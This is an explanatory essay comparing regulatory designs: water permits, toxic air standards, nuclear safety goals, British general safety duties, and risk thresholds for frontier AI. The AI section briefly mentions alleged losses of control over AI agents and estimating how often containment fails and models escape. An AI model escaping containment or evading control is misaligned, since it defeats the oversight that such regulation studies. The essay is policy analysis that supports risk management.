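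Congress tried a more precise approach in 1965. Each state had to decide what its interstate waters were for, such as drinking, fishing or industry, and set water quality standards to protect those uses. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, if a polluter violated a standard, the government could ask for a lawsuit 180 days after notifying the polluter.

A minimum oxygen level for a river is a specific limit in that an inspector can measure it. But it applies to the river as a whole, and the government has to sue a particular polluter. Suppose five factories discharge waste into the same stretch of water, the oxygen falls below the minimum and the fish die. Each factory can plausibly blame the other four. To win, the government needs to know what each one released, how the wastes mixed and which of them used up the oxygen. In the 1960s it had almost no data on industrial discharges. Auditors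 who checked state permit files for 80 plants along one stretch of the Mississippi found the amount of waste recorded for only 52.

By the end of 1970 the government had issued 14 notices of violation under the 1965 law, and none had gone beyond informal talks. Many standards were not in force. Muskie told the Senate that only 27 of the 54 states and territories had standards that were fully approved, more than four years after the deadline for submitting them.

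### A permit for every pipe

Muskie's committee proposed to limit what came out of the pipe. Muskie explained that, with such limits, the EPA's head "need not search for a precise link between pollution and water quality". He quoted the law professor William Rodgers, who looked forward to an end to "useless two million dollar studies proving that sulfite waste liquor harms oysters".

In October 1972, Congress passed what is now known as the Clean Water Act over President Nixon's veto. The law prohibits any discharge from a "point source", such as a pipe or ditch, into the waters it covers unless the discharger has a permit. The EPA or an approved state issues the permits, which last up to five years. A permit contains limits or treatment requirements, which can be numerical, such as a range of acidity, or written in words, according to PennFuture's *2025 Supreme Court Environmental Decisions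 Recap*.

Most of the limits are based on treatment technology. The EPA studies an industry, works out what plants can achieve with a given level of treatment, and publishes limits for the whole category, which permit writers copy into individual permits. Where no national limit exists, the permit writer uses judgment to set one for that plant. Over a month, for example, the treated water from a sewage works may contain on average no more than 30 milligrams per litre of organic waste, measured by the oxygen it uses up, and the works must remove at least 85% of that waste.

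The operator takes the samples and sends the results to the regulator. A plant that reports a monthly average of 34 milligrams has reported its own violation, and neither the EPA nor a citizens' group suing in its place has to prove that the discharge caused harm or that the operator was careless. Because operators could falsify their results, the Act makes false reporting a crime and gives inspectors the right to enter plants. Muskie complained that federal officials had no such right before 1972.

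The limits tightened in two stages. By July 1977, industrial plants had to meet limits based on the "best practicable" technology, which the EPA took to mean roughly the average performance of the best existing plants. By 1983, they were to meet limits based on the "best available" technology that was economically achievable, which could mean the performance of the single best plant. Congress later moved the second deadline to 1984 and then, for limits that the EPA had been slow to write, to 1989. Companies therefore knew years ahead that the limits would tighten, though not always what the new limits would be.

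Congress kept the older approach as a backstop. If a river would still fail its quality standard after every plant had met the technology limits, the permits had to include whatever stricter limits the river needed. Officials then had the difficult task of working out how discharges affected water quality, but only for those rivers.

### Twenty years of an "ample margin of safety"

Congress took the opposite approach to toxic air pollution. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and then limit emissions of each to a level that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". This placed a general duty on the EPA, which had to decide what was safe before it could set a numerical limit for any factory.

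By 1990 the EPA had listed eight pollutants and issued standards for seven of them: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, arsenic and radioactive substances. It had not finished the standard for the eighth, coke oven emissions. Meanwhile, American industry was emitting more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air pollutants a year, according to the EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*.

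The main difficulty was that nearly all the pollutants the EPA listed or planned to list were carcinogens with no known safe dose. Read literally, an ample margin of safety for such a substance might mean no emissions at all. The EPA calculated that a zero limit for all of them would end coal and nuclear power, steelmaking, oil refining and the smelting of almost any metal. Once the EPA listed a pollutant, the law gave it a fixed period to issue a standard or find that the pollutant was not hazardous. Because the EPA didn't know whether the standard had to be zero, it had a good reason not to list anything. Marchant and Brownell (1989), in *Vinyl Chloride*, likewise blamed a "fundamental dispute" over what the EPA could consider and how much risk was acceptable.

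Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, shows how long that dispute could last. In 1976 the EPA estimated that emissions were causing up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living near the plants. It required the best available controls, which would cut emissions by 95% and, on the agency's assumptions, leave at most about one cancer a year. It never said whether that was safe. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, arguing that the law allowed the EPA to consider only health, and the agency settled by proposing stricter limits in 1977. It then took no final action for more than seven years and in 1985 withdrew the proposal as too costly and beyond what proven technology could achieve.

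Another environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, challenged the withdrawal, arguing that the limit had to be zero where science could not identify a safe level. The EPA argued that it could require the best available technology and nothing more. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the full D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected both positions in an opinion by Judge Robert Bork.

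Bork held that the EPA first had to decide what level of emissions was "safe", considering only health. Following the Supreme Court's Benzene decision, he added that "safe" meant a risk that was acceptable "in the world in which we live", not the absence of risk. The EPA could then set the limit lower to provide the ample margin, and only at this step could it consider cost and technology. At the hearing, the judges had exposed the flaw in the EPA's approach by asking about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. The agency's lawyer answered that the EPA could set the limit at 99 if going lower would cost far too much.

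The decision gave the EPA a method that did not require closing whole industries, but it came 17 years after the statute and left the agency to decide the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable. In a 1989 rule on benzene emissions, the EPA said it would generally consider a lifetime cancer risk of up to 1 in 10,000 acceptable for the most exposed person, and would then try to reduce the risk to 1 in a million for as many people as possible.

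### The 1990 redesign

Congress did not wait to see how well this would work. In 1990 it rewrote section 112, putting technology first and risk second.

Congress listed 189 pollutants in the new section itself, so the EPA did not have to justify regulating each one. A requirement for substance-by-substance proof later defeated OSHA's attempt to set limits for 428 chemicals at once. The EPA then had to list the kinds of plant that emitted the 189 pollutants and write standards for each kind. The strictest rules apply to "major sources", which emit, or could emit, at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. For smaller sources, such as petrol stations, the EPA can choose looser standards based on generally available technology.

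For major sources, the law requires the greatest reduction that the EPA finds achievable, taking cost into account. Cost cannot weaken the standard below a minimum, though, which comes from what plants already do. The text of section 112, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, sets that minimum in three ways:

- A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant.
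- In a category with 30 or more existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%.
- In a category with fewer than 30, it must be at least as strict as the average of the best five.

In a hypothetical industry of 50 equal-sized plants, the cleanest 12 per cent are six plants. If those six emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams per tonne of product, and the other 44 emit 20 grams each, the EPA cannot set a limit looser than the six plants' average of 24 ÷ 6 = 4 grams.

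| | Before the limit | After a 4-gram limit |
|---|---|---|
| Six cleanest plants | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| Other 44 plants | 20 each | 4 each |
| Average of all 50 | 18.1 | 3.9 |

Emissions fall by 78%, although the limit requires only what the better plants already achieve. Two of the six leaders also have to improve, because they emit more than their group's average. A new plant would have to meet a limit of 2 grams. In practice, the EPA adds a statistical allowance for variation between tests at each plant, so real limits are usually somewhat looser than the plain average.

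The EPA could do this calculation without knowing how many people the pollutant harms, but it needed emissions data. The 12% is a share of the plants it has data for, so if only 25 of the 50 had reported, the limit would be based on three plants.

The rule works less well for small industries. With 20 plants and the same leaders, the best five would average 3.4 grams, which is reasonable. But in an industry of six plants, where two emit 2 and 3 grams and the others emit 20, the best five include three that emit 20. The minimum is then 65 ÷ 5 = 13 grams, more than six times what the cleanest plant emits. The EPA can set a stricter limit if it finds one achievable, but then it has to justify the cost.

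Congress also required the EPA to finish standards for 40 categories of source within two years and for all categories within ten. Existing plants then had up to three years to comply. If the EPA missed a deadline by 18 months, plants in that category had to apply for individual permits, with limits that the permitting authority judged equivalent to the missing standard. Industry had gained from every year of delay under the old section, but now delay could leave a company negotiating its own limit without knowing what the national standard would eventually require.

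Within eight years of setting a technology standard for major sources, the EPA must assess the remaining risk and tighten the standard if it doesn't protect people with an ample margin of safety. For carcinogens, the EPA still uses its 1989 approach, which the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) describes as a "fuzzy bright line". If the most exposed neighbour's lifetime cancer risk is 200 in a million, the EPA must reduce it. If the risk is below 1 in a million, the EPA can leave the standard unchanged. At 50 in a million, the EPA has discretion and can weigh the cost of reducing the risk further.

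The EPA must also check every eight years whether better technology has become available. The statute requires the risk review only once, which is a problem when the science changes. In 2006 the EPA reviewed the remaining risk from plants that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide. Ten years later it concluded that the gas was a far more potent carcinogen than it had assumed. In 2024 it did a second risk review, taking the view that the law allowed it.

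### Results

The EPA had regulated seven pollutants in the twenty years before section 112 was redesigned, and it has since issued standards for more than 100 categories of source. Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992), lawyers writing soon after the redesign, thought the new section might prove no more effective than the old one. They were right to expect delays, since the EPA finished the first round of standards about four years late, but wrong about how many standards it would issue. By the agency's count, national emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by 74% between 1990 and 2017, partly because of cleaner vehicles and fuels, which other rules cover.

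Since 1990, the EPA has added one substance to the list, 1-bromopropane in 2022, and removed four. Adding a pollutant still requires evidence of harm, so the old difficulty remains for any chemical that Congress did not list.

American rivers are also cleaner, though it is harder to tell how much the permits contributed. David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro's *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (2019) analysed 50 million pollution readings from 240,000 sites and found that the share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. It traced part of the improvement to federal grants for sewage works but did not isolate the effect of industrial permits. More than half of river and stream miles still violated pollution standards. One reason is that the permits do not cover most runoff from farms and logging, which Legal Planet's *Happy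 50th Anniversary, Federal Clean Water Act* (2022) calls a more serious threat today than pollution from pipes. The country also did not come close to meeting Congress's goal of ending all discharges by 1985.

### The economists' objections

Many economists disliked technology-based limits from the start and preferred a charge on each unit of pollution. *New Legislation for Water Quality*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, reported soon after the 1972 law passed that some people thought it had put the federal programme on "a questionable track". The best-known later critique, *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985) by the law professors Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart, argued that uniform technology requirements waste money and discourage innovation.

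A hypothetical example illustrates the argument about waste. Suppose two plants each emit 20 tonnes of a pollutant, and one can cut emissions for $100 a tonne while the other would spend $1,000. A rule requiring each to cut 10 tonnes would cost them $11,000 in total. The same reduction would cost $2,000 if the first plant made all of it. A charge of $500 per tonne emitted would produce this cheaper result without the regulator knowing either plant's costs, because only the first plant would save money by cutting.

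A charge also rewards a plant for every further tonne it cuts. Under a 4-gram limit, a plant that already emits 4 grams gains nothing by reaching 3, and doing so might help show the EPA that a stricter limit is achievable. Tougher limits for new plants can also encourage owners to keep old ones running.

Ackerman and Stewart were responding to another law professor, Howard Latin, who had defended uniform limits in *Ideal versus Real Regulatory Efficiency* (1985). Latin argued that critics were comparing real regulation with an ideal alternative, and that uniform limits are cheaper to write, easier to enforce and harder for companies to manipulate than rules tailored to each plant or river. The history of water pollution regulation before 1972 strongly supports his case against tailored rules. It is weaker evidence against a pollution charge, which, like a uniform limit, requires only a measurement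 at the pipe and no proof of harm. But someone would have to set the charge, and basing it on damage would bring back much of the uncertainty that technology limits avoid.

Location matters more because toxic air pollutants are usually most concentrated near their source. In the two-plant example, the second plant's neighbours would therefore get no protection, which makes the savings much less attractive for a carcinogen than for a pollutant that spreads widely. National limits also prevent states from competing for factories by tolerating more pollution, a practice several northern states had complained about in the 1960s.

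The charge of rigidity is partly mistaken. Where feasible, section 112 requires the EPA to set a numerical emission limit for a plant, which its operator can usually meet with any equipment or process. Congress also tried to reward early action. A plant that cut its toxic emissions by 90% before the EPA proposed a standard could get six extra years to meet it. But the basic problem with incentives remains between reviews, and eight years is a long time for a rule to lag behind better technology.

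### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Supreme Court limited what the EPA can put in a water permit. San Francisco's permit for a sewage treatment plant prohibited the city in general terms from contributing to a violation of water quality standards. The Court held 5–4 that the EPA cannot use such "end-result" terms, which make a discharger "responsible for the quality of the water" it discharges into, as quoted in SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The agency must itself determine what steps the discharger has to take, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Rejects EPA Sewage Permits in San Francisco Win* (2025).

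Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion relied partly on the history before 1972, when regulators had to work backwards from a polluted river to find the polluter. The disputed terms were also hard to reconcile with the "permit shield", which protects a discharger that complies with its permit. *Supreme Court Narrows EPA's Authority to Set Limitations in Clean Water Act Permits* (Jackman, Banks and Lourié) describes this protection. A city can't know whether it is complying if that depends on what everyone else puts in the water. The ruling makes dischargers' obligations clearer but gives the regulator more work. If the EPA lacks the information to write a specific limit, it can no longer use a general one instead.

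Congress has weakened the limits on toxic air pollution. In June 2025 it passed a law cancelling a 2024 rule on seven especially persistent pollutants, including mercury. That rule had kept major sources under the strict standards even after their emissions fell below the 10-ton and 25-ton thresholds. Those plants can now move to the looser rules for small sources. Supporters said the repeal would reward companies for cutting emissions, while opponents said it would let emissions rise again. Congress also revoked a standard for rubber tyre factories.

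President Trump has used an exemption in section 112 far more widely. The president can exempt a plant from a standard for two years at a time after finding that the necessary technology is not available and that the exemption serves national security. *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) reports, from 3,000 pages of emails in which companies requested exemptions, that more than 180 facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico had received one by May 2026. About 250,000 people live within a mile of these sites. The finding that technology is unavailable is hard to justify for any limit based on the best-performing plants, since those plants already have the technology. It is more plausible where the EPA has set a stricter limit than that minimum.

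In 2024, after reviewing improvements in technology, the EPA adopted stricter limits for coal-fired power plants. The limits covered soot, which the EPA measures as a stand-in for toxic metals other than mercury, and mercury from plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. The EPA repealed them in February 2026. It expects the repeal to save the power industry hundreds of millions of dollars, increase emissions of mercury and other metals, and leave retail electricity prices unchanged. In April a senator introduced a resolution to overturn the repeal, but the Senate voted against taking it up, and the older, looser limits apply.

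## Nuclear power: putting numbers on "adequate protection", and the same idea for AI

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires reactors to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". This is as vague as the "ample margin of safety" from toxic air pollution that Congress asked for sixteen years later. Congress left the definition to the Atomic Energy Commission and later to its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed American reactors since 1975. The regulators relied on detailed design rules, and the NRC did not set a numerical target for risk until 1986.

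### Design rules without a number

In the 1950s nobody had enough experience with power reactors to estimate how often they would fail, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). Regulators instead chose a set of severe accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and made each applicant show, using pessimistic assumptions, that its plant would survive them. They also required "defence in depth", meaning several barriers in a row, so that no single failure would release radiation.

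Many of these rules set specific limits. In a cooling accident, for example, the metal tubes that hold the fuel must stay below 2,200°F. The NRC presumes that a plant following its rules provides adequate protection, though it can demand more if it learns of a new hazard. As with pollution permits, inspectors check only for compliance. But nobody had worked out how much risk remained at a plant that met every rule.

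### The 1986 safety goals

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety objectives better, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, drafted trial goals the next year. The panel used coal as one yardstick. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, and proposed a maximum of 10 delayed cancer deaths from nuclear power for the same output, with a target of fewer than two.

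The NRC adopted its final goals in August 1986, after a two-year trial. The two qualitative goals are that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and that their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives measure whether plants meet these goals, and each sets the limit at 0.1% of a risk people already face.

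| Cause of death | Who counts | Ordinary risk per year | 0.1% of that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (prompt death) | people within 1 mile of the plant | about 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 million |
| Cancer | people within 10 miles | about 2 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |

For prompt deaths, the calculation is 5 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁷. If 2,000 people lived within a mile of a plant, this would allow an average of one prompt death from reactor accidents every 1,000 years.

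The commissioners chose the 0.1% figure by judgement. They thought it low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern about it, and they added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

The goals cover only deaths. The NRC never set a goal for contaminated land, although its staff pointed out that Chernobyl had shown how large that loss could be. The commission reconsidered after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where radiation killed nobody promptly but well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The advisory committee favoured exploring a change, but in 2013 the commissioners chose only to update their cost-benefit guidance.

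### Calculating the risk of a meltdown

To compare a plant with these goals, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a power cut or a burst pipe, and trace what happens as each safety system works or fails. They multiply the probabilities along each path to get its frequency, then add up the frequencies of the paths that end in a damaged reactor core to get the core damage frequency. In later stages, they estimate how much radiation would escape and how many people it would kill.

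Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start once in 50 attempts. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in 1 of 2,500 outages, so the plant loses all power about once in 50,000 years. If operators restore power in time in half of those cases, this sequence of failures damages the core about once in 100,000 years. But if a single cause, such as a flood, disables both generators in 1 of 100 outages, the same sequence damages the core about once in 4,000 years.

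The last stage is the hardest to calculate, because deaths depend on the wind, the number of people nearby and how quickly they leave. The advisory committee considered it impractical to rely on the health objectives alone for individual plants, so the NRC uses targets from earlier in the chain as stand-ins:

- **Core damage:** less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation.
- **Large early release,** before people nearby can evacuate: less than once in 100,000 years.
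- **Large release** of any kind: less than once in a million years.

The first two fit the health goal reasonably well. If core damage occurs once in 10,000 years and the containment building fails early in a tenth of those accidents, a large early release occurs once in 100,000 years. If such a release has a 1 in 20 chance of killing somebody living within a mile, that person's risk is 5 in 10 million a year.

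The third target doesn't match the health objectives. NRC staff spent years trying to define a "large" release, and concluded in 1993 that any definition, combined with a frequency of one in a million, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than those objectives. The commissioners let the staff stop working on a definition. A substitute target that is easier to measure can therefore change the policy without anyone deciding to change it.

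### What the accidents showed

The first full assessment of American reactors, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. A reactor core at Three Mile Island melted after the industry had accumulated roughly 500 reactor-years. If the estimate had been right, the chance of a meltdown by then would have been about 2.5%. One accident can't refute the estimate, but reviewers had already found that the study understated its uncertainty, and the NRC had withdrawn its support for the study's summary two months before the accident.

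The study was more successful at identifying what could go wrong. It had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the giant pipe breaks that the design rules focused on. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The accident strengthened the case for the method but weakened confidence in its estimates of total risk.

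At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the outside power and a tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators, much as in the flood example above. Three reactor cores melted. By then the world's reactors had run for about 14,000 years in total, so the American target of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years would imply about 1.4 accidents. There had been three, counting only the major ones at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Even at the target rate, chance would produce at least three about one time in six, and foreign reactors did not have to meet the target, so the count is only weak evidence that reactors were missing it.

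The more serious problem was that the plant's owner had left a hazard out of its planning, and a risk assessment cannot correct for a hazard that the company prefers not to include. In 2008 the company's engineers had calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, far above the height the plant could withstand, but the company did not raise its defences. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a pattern of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the accident.

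The results also depend heavily on who does the calculation. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) compared Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts originally estimated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was twice as likely.

### Whether the goals are binding

The safety goals are not legal requirements. In 1990 the commissioners noted that the plants they had sampled did better than the health objectives, but decided the risk estimates were still too uncertain to use as licensing standards. The NRC uses the goals to judge whether its rules are good enough for reactors in general. A plant must comply with the rules, but nobody has to prove in a licensing case that it meets the 5-in-10-million objective.

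The goals matter most when the NRC wants to add a requirement for existing plants. The agency must show that the change would substantially increase safety and justify its cost, unless it is necessary for adequate protection or compliance with existing rules. Staff use the core damage target to screen such proposals, and they normally drop one that would barely reduce the frequency of core damage. In a 1998 paper, NRC staff cited the commissioners' guidance that the goals define "how safe is safe enough", which means the goals also restrain the NRC from adding requirements.

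### Changes at the NRC in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months. The new rules must balance safety against the economic and national security benefits of nuclear energy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The NRC must now decide within 18 months whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running. *Executive Order 14300* (2025) also calls for staff cuts.

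The NRC published most of the rewrite as proposals in the summer of 2026, including a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing that Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called possibly the most consequential in a generation. The first major reactor rule to become final, in October, lets applicants use test data from reactors built under Energy Department or War Department programmes, but applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). A second rule that month is meant to resolve most contested licensing hearings in about a year (Newsroom America). In November the NRC narrowed the role of the advisory committee that had drafted the first safety goals to significant safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory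 Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

One proposal would remove a general duty and keep the specific limit. For about 50 years, anyone using radioactive material has had to keep radiation doses below fixed maximums and "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the second requirement. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that the maximums would stay the same, and companies would have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached them. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". The change would also remove much of the legal pressure to reduce doses that are already well below the maximum. Economists found the same weakness in fixed pollution limits. The NRC says it expects its remaining standards and industry practice to prevent doses from rising. It planned to issue the final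 rule within months.

### Risk thresholds for AI

Frontier developers' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. A company might, for example, require stronger security for any model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. A risk threshold instead sets a maximum for the probability or expected size of the harm. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable, but the commitment allowed them to define that point using capability thresholds alone.

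*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. Ideally, a regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, because companies have less legitimacy to decide this for everyone else. Experts would then model how a capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would otherwise exceed the limit. Companies would base most of their decisions on capability tests, which are much more reliable than risk estimates. The paper cites the NRC as a precedent, which uses its goals to shape safety requirements.

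Suppose, as an invented example, that a regulator decides a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty biological attack. Suppose also that experts estimate that ten groups attempt one each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so the existing risk is 1 in 10,000. A model that doubles each group's chance of success adds another 1 in 10,000, which is the limit. The capability threshold is therefore a doubling of a group's chance of success, and evaluators can look for signs of that in controlled trials. But if there are actually 100 such groups, the existing risk is 1 in 1,000, and a model that improves their chances by only 10% reaches the limit.

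Companies accept some risk each time they release a model, but without a risk threshold they don't have to state how much. A limit set in advance makes it harder for them to decide afterwards that whatever risk the tests found was acceptable. It also makes different dangers comparable. If one capability threshold allows a hundred times more expected deaths than another, the company is probably spending its safety budget badly.

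Other industries offer little guidance on what the number should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The number also depends on what counts as existing risk. If each company may count its competitors' models as existing risk, all of them can release dangerous models while each claims to have added very little risk.

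### Whether anyone can calculate the probability

The main objection is that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of such events and no agreed model of how one would happen. Koessler and colleagues largely accept this, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

The most detailed attempt so far at a calculation concerns cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four quantities:

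expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

If 100 attackers each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, the loss is $5 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by half, the loss rises to about $25 million a year, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Language models simulating experts supplied estimates for all nine scenarios, and a human expert checked them for implausible values. The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven scenarios and reduced it in the other two. The researchers attribute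 the reductions partly to the simulated experts giving overly narrow ranges.

In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the total increase were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet, but argue that publishing them is useful because experts can see which quantity they disagree about. This is a good reason to do the research, but it does not make the total reliable. The total is the product of four estimates, so their errors multiply. If all four are three times too high, the total is 81 times too high. Even if errors of this size are independent and partly cancel out, the total will typically be off by a factor of about nine.

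Nuclear engineers in 1975 had no record of large power-reactor meltdowns either, as defenders of numerical estimates can fairly point out, but they had failure rates for pumps and valves and knew how the parts of a plant fitted together. AI researchers have no comparable list of parts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that attackers in cybercrime adapt to new defences, which quickly makes models built on past data obsolete. Kierans and colleagues, who favour the nuclear comparison, concede that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear. They suggest borrowing a different nuclear tool, the safety case, which is a structured written argument that a system is safe enough.

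The lack of data is partly fixable. In 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators made a similar mistake without serious damage. The NRC has since used such near misses to estimate the risk of core damage. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting reports of near misses for AI, and by 2026 there were examples, such as the losses of control over agents that California alleges in its suit against OpenAI. If analysts also knew how many tests were run and which safeguards were in place, they could estimate how often containment fails. They would still have to guess how often an escape leads to catastrophe, and each new generation of models could change both rates.

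For now, the objection rules out a binding risk threshold but not the more modest version that Koessler and colleagues propose. If experts' estimates differ as widely as in the earlier test environment example, a legal maximum would lead to the same argument in front of a regulator. The NRC had far better data and still declined to make its own goals binding. European rules, which require safeguards proportionate to a risk's severity and probability, face the same difficulty.

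A binding threshold would also give developers a strong incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures, or that separate outside assessors each estimate one step, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. This would make it harder for a company to steer the total. But someone would still have to choose which scenarios to assess, and the worst mistake at Fukushima was made in that kind of choice, by planning for too small a tsunami.

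## British general duties: workplaces, offshore platforms, banks and online services

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 covers nearly every workplace in Britain. It requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase much like the one the NRC wants to drop. Like the American general duty clause, this duty does not specify what an employer has to do. But in Britain the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, which makes the duty much easier to enforce.

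The Act came from a government committee under Lord Robens, which reported in 1972. Britain then had detailed safety rules for each industry and a separate inspectorate for many of them. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) recounts that the committee concluded there was "too much law". Much of it had little to do with real dangers, and its volume encouraged people at work to think that safety was the government's job. The committee wanted companies to regulate themselves more effectively. Parliament responded with broad duties and a single regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

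### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

The leading case on the phrase, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), is older than the Act. A miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, and the Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to remove it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant by comparison. The Board lost. It had to justify leaving that particular roadway unsupported, and the cost of shoring up all the others was irrelevant.

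This is the Hand formula weighted in favour of safety. Under *Edwards*, an employer can leave out a precaution only if

B > k × P × L,

where k is some number well above 1. Courts have never fixed k. If it is 3, the break-even probability in the earlier example of a $20 million safeguard against a $1 billion loss falls from 2% to about 0.7%.

Section 40 of the Act reverses the burden of proof. In a prosecution for failing to do what was reasonably practicable, "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Defence of reasonable practicability*, the prosecution first has to show that the work exposed people to a risk of injury, but does not have to identify specific things the employer did wrong.

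The two changes matter most when nobody knows the probability. Suppose a court hears estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10%, as in the earlier example, and decides that the true figure is as likely to be above 1% as below it. Someone suing for negligence would lose, because they could not show that the figure was more likely than not to be above 2%. A British employer facing prosecution would also lose, because it could not show that the figure was more likely than not to be below 0.7%.

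That is hard on a defendant in a criminal case, and the rule was controversial from the start. In 1975 an MP asked the government to put the burden back on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because he said defendants "will already have considered" what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard (1975)). His argument is a good one for a company that has done the analysis its duty requires, since it only has to produce that analysis. Lower courts later disagreed about section 40, until the Court of Appeal upheld it in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* in December 2002. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* describes the ruling as appearing to settle the matter.

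HSE can issue approved codes of practice, which describe ways for employers to meet the duty in a particular kind of work. Breaking a code is not in itself an offence. But if a prosecutor shows that an employer did not follow a relevant part of a code, the court must treat a breach of the duty as proved unless the employer shows that it met the legal requirement another way. For example, a code might recommend testing a chain every six months, while a company tests it every two years but has fitted a sensor that detects cracks. The company can avoid conviction if it proves that this arrangement meets the legal requirement. A code therefore gives employers much of the precision of a specific limit without requiring them all to use the same method.

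### What happened to deaths at work

More than 650 people a year died at work when the Act became law (Elliott and Appleby, *Legislation and proportionality*). The number had fallen to 495 by 1981, 217 by 2005/06 and 126 by 2025/26, a drop of about four-fifths in half a century (BTO, *HSE annual work-related fatalities*, 2026).

Elliott and Appleby call the Act's impact "startling", but acknowledge that other social and economic trends may have contributed. Britain closed nearly all its coal mines and much of its heavy industry over the same period, and office workers are much less likely to die at work than miners. Better machinery and emergency medicine would have saved lives too. HSE also enforces many detailed regulations alongside the general duties, so even if the law caused the entire drop in deaths, the drop would not show whether the general duties or the detailed regulations were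 responsible.

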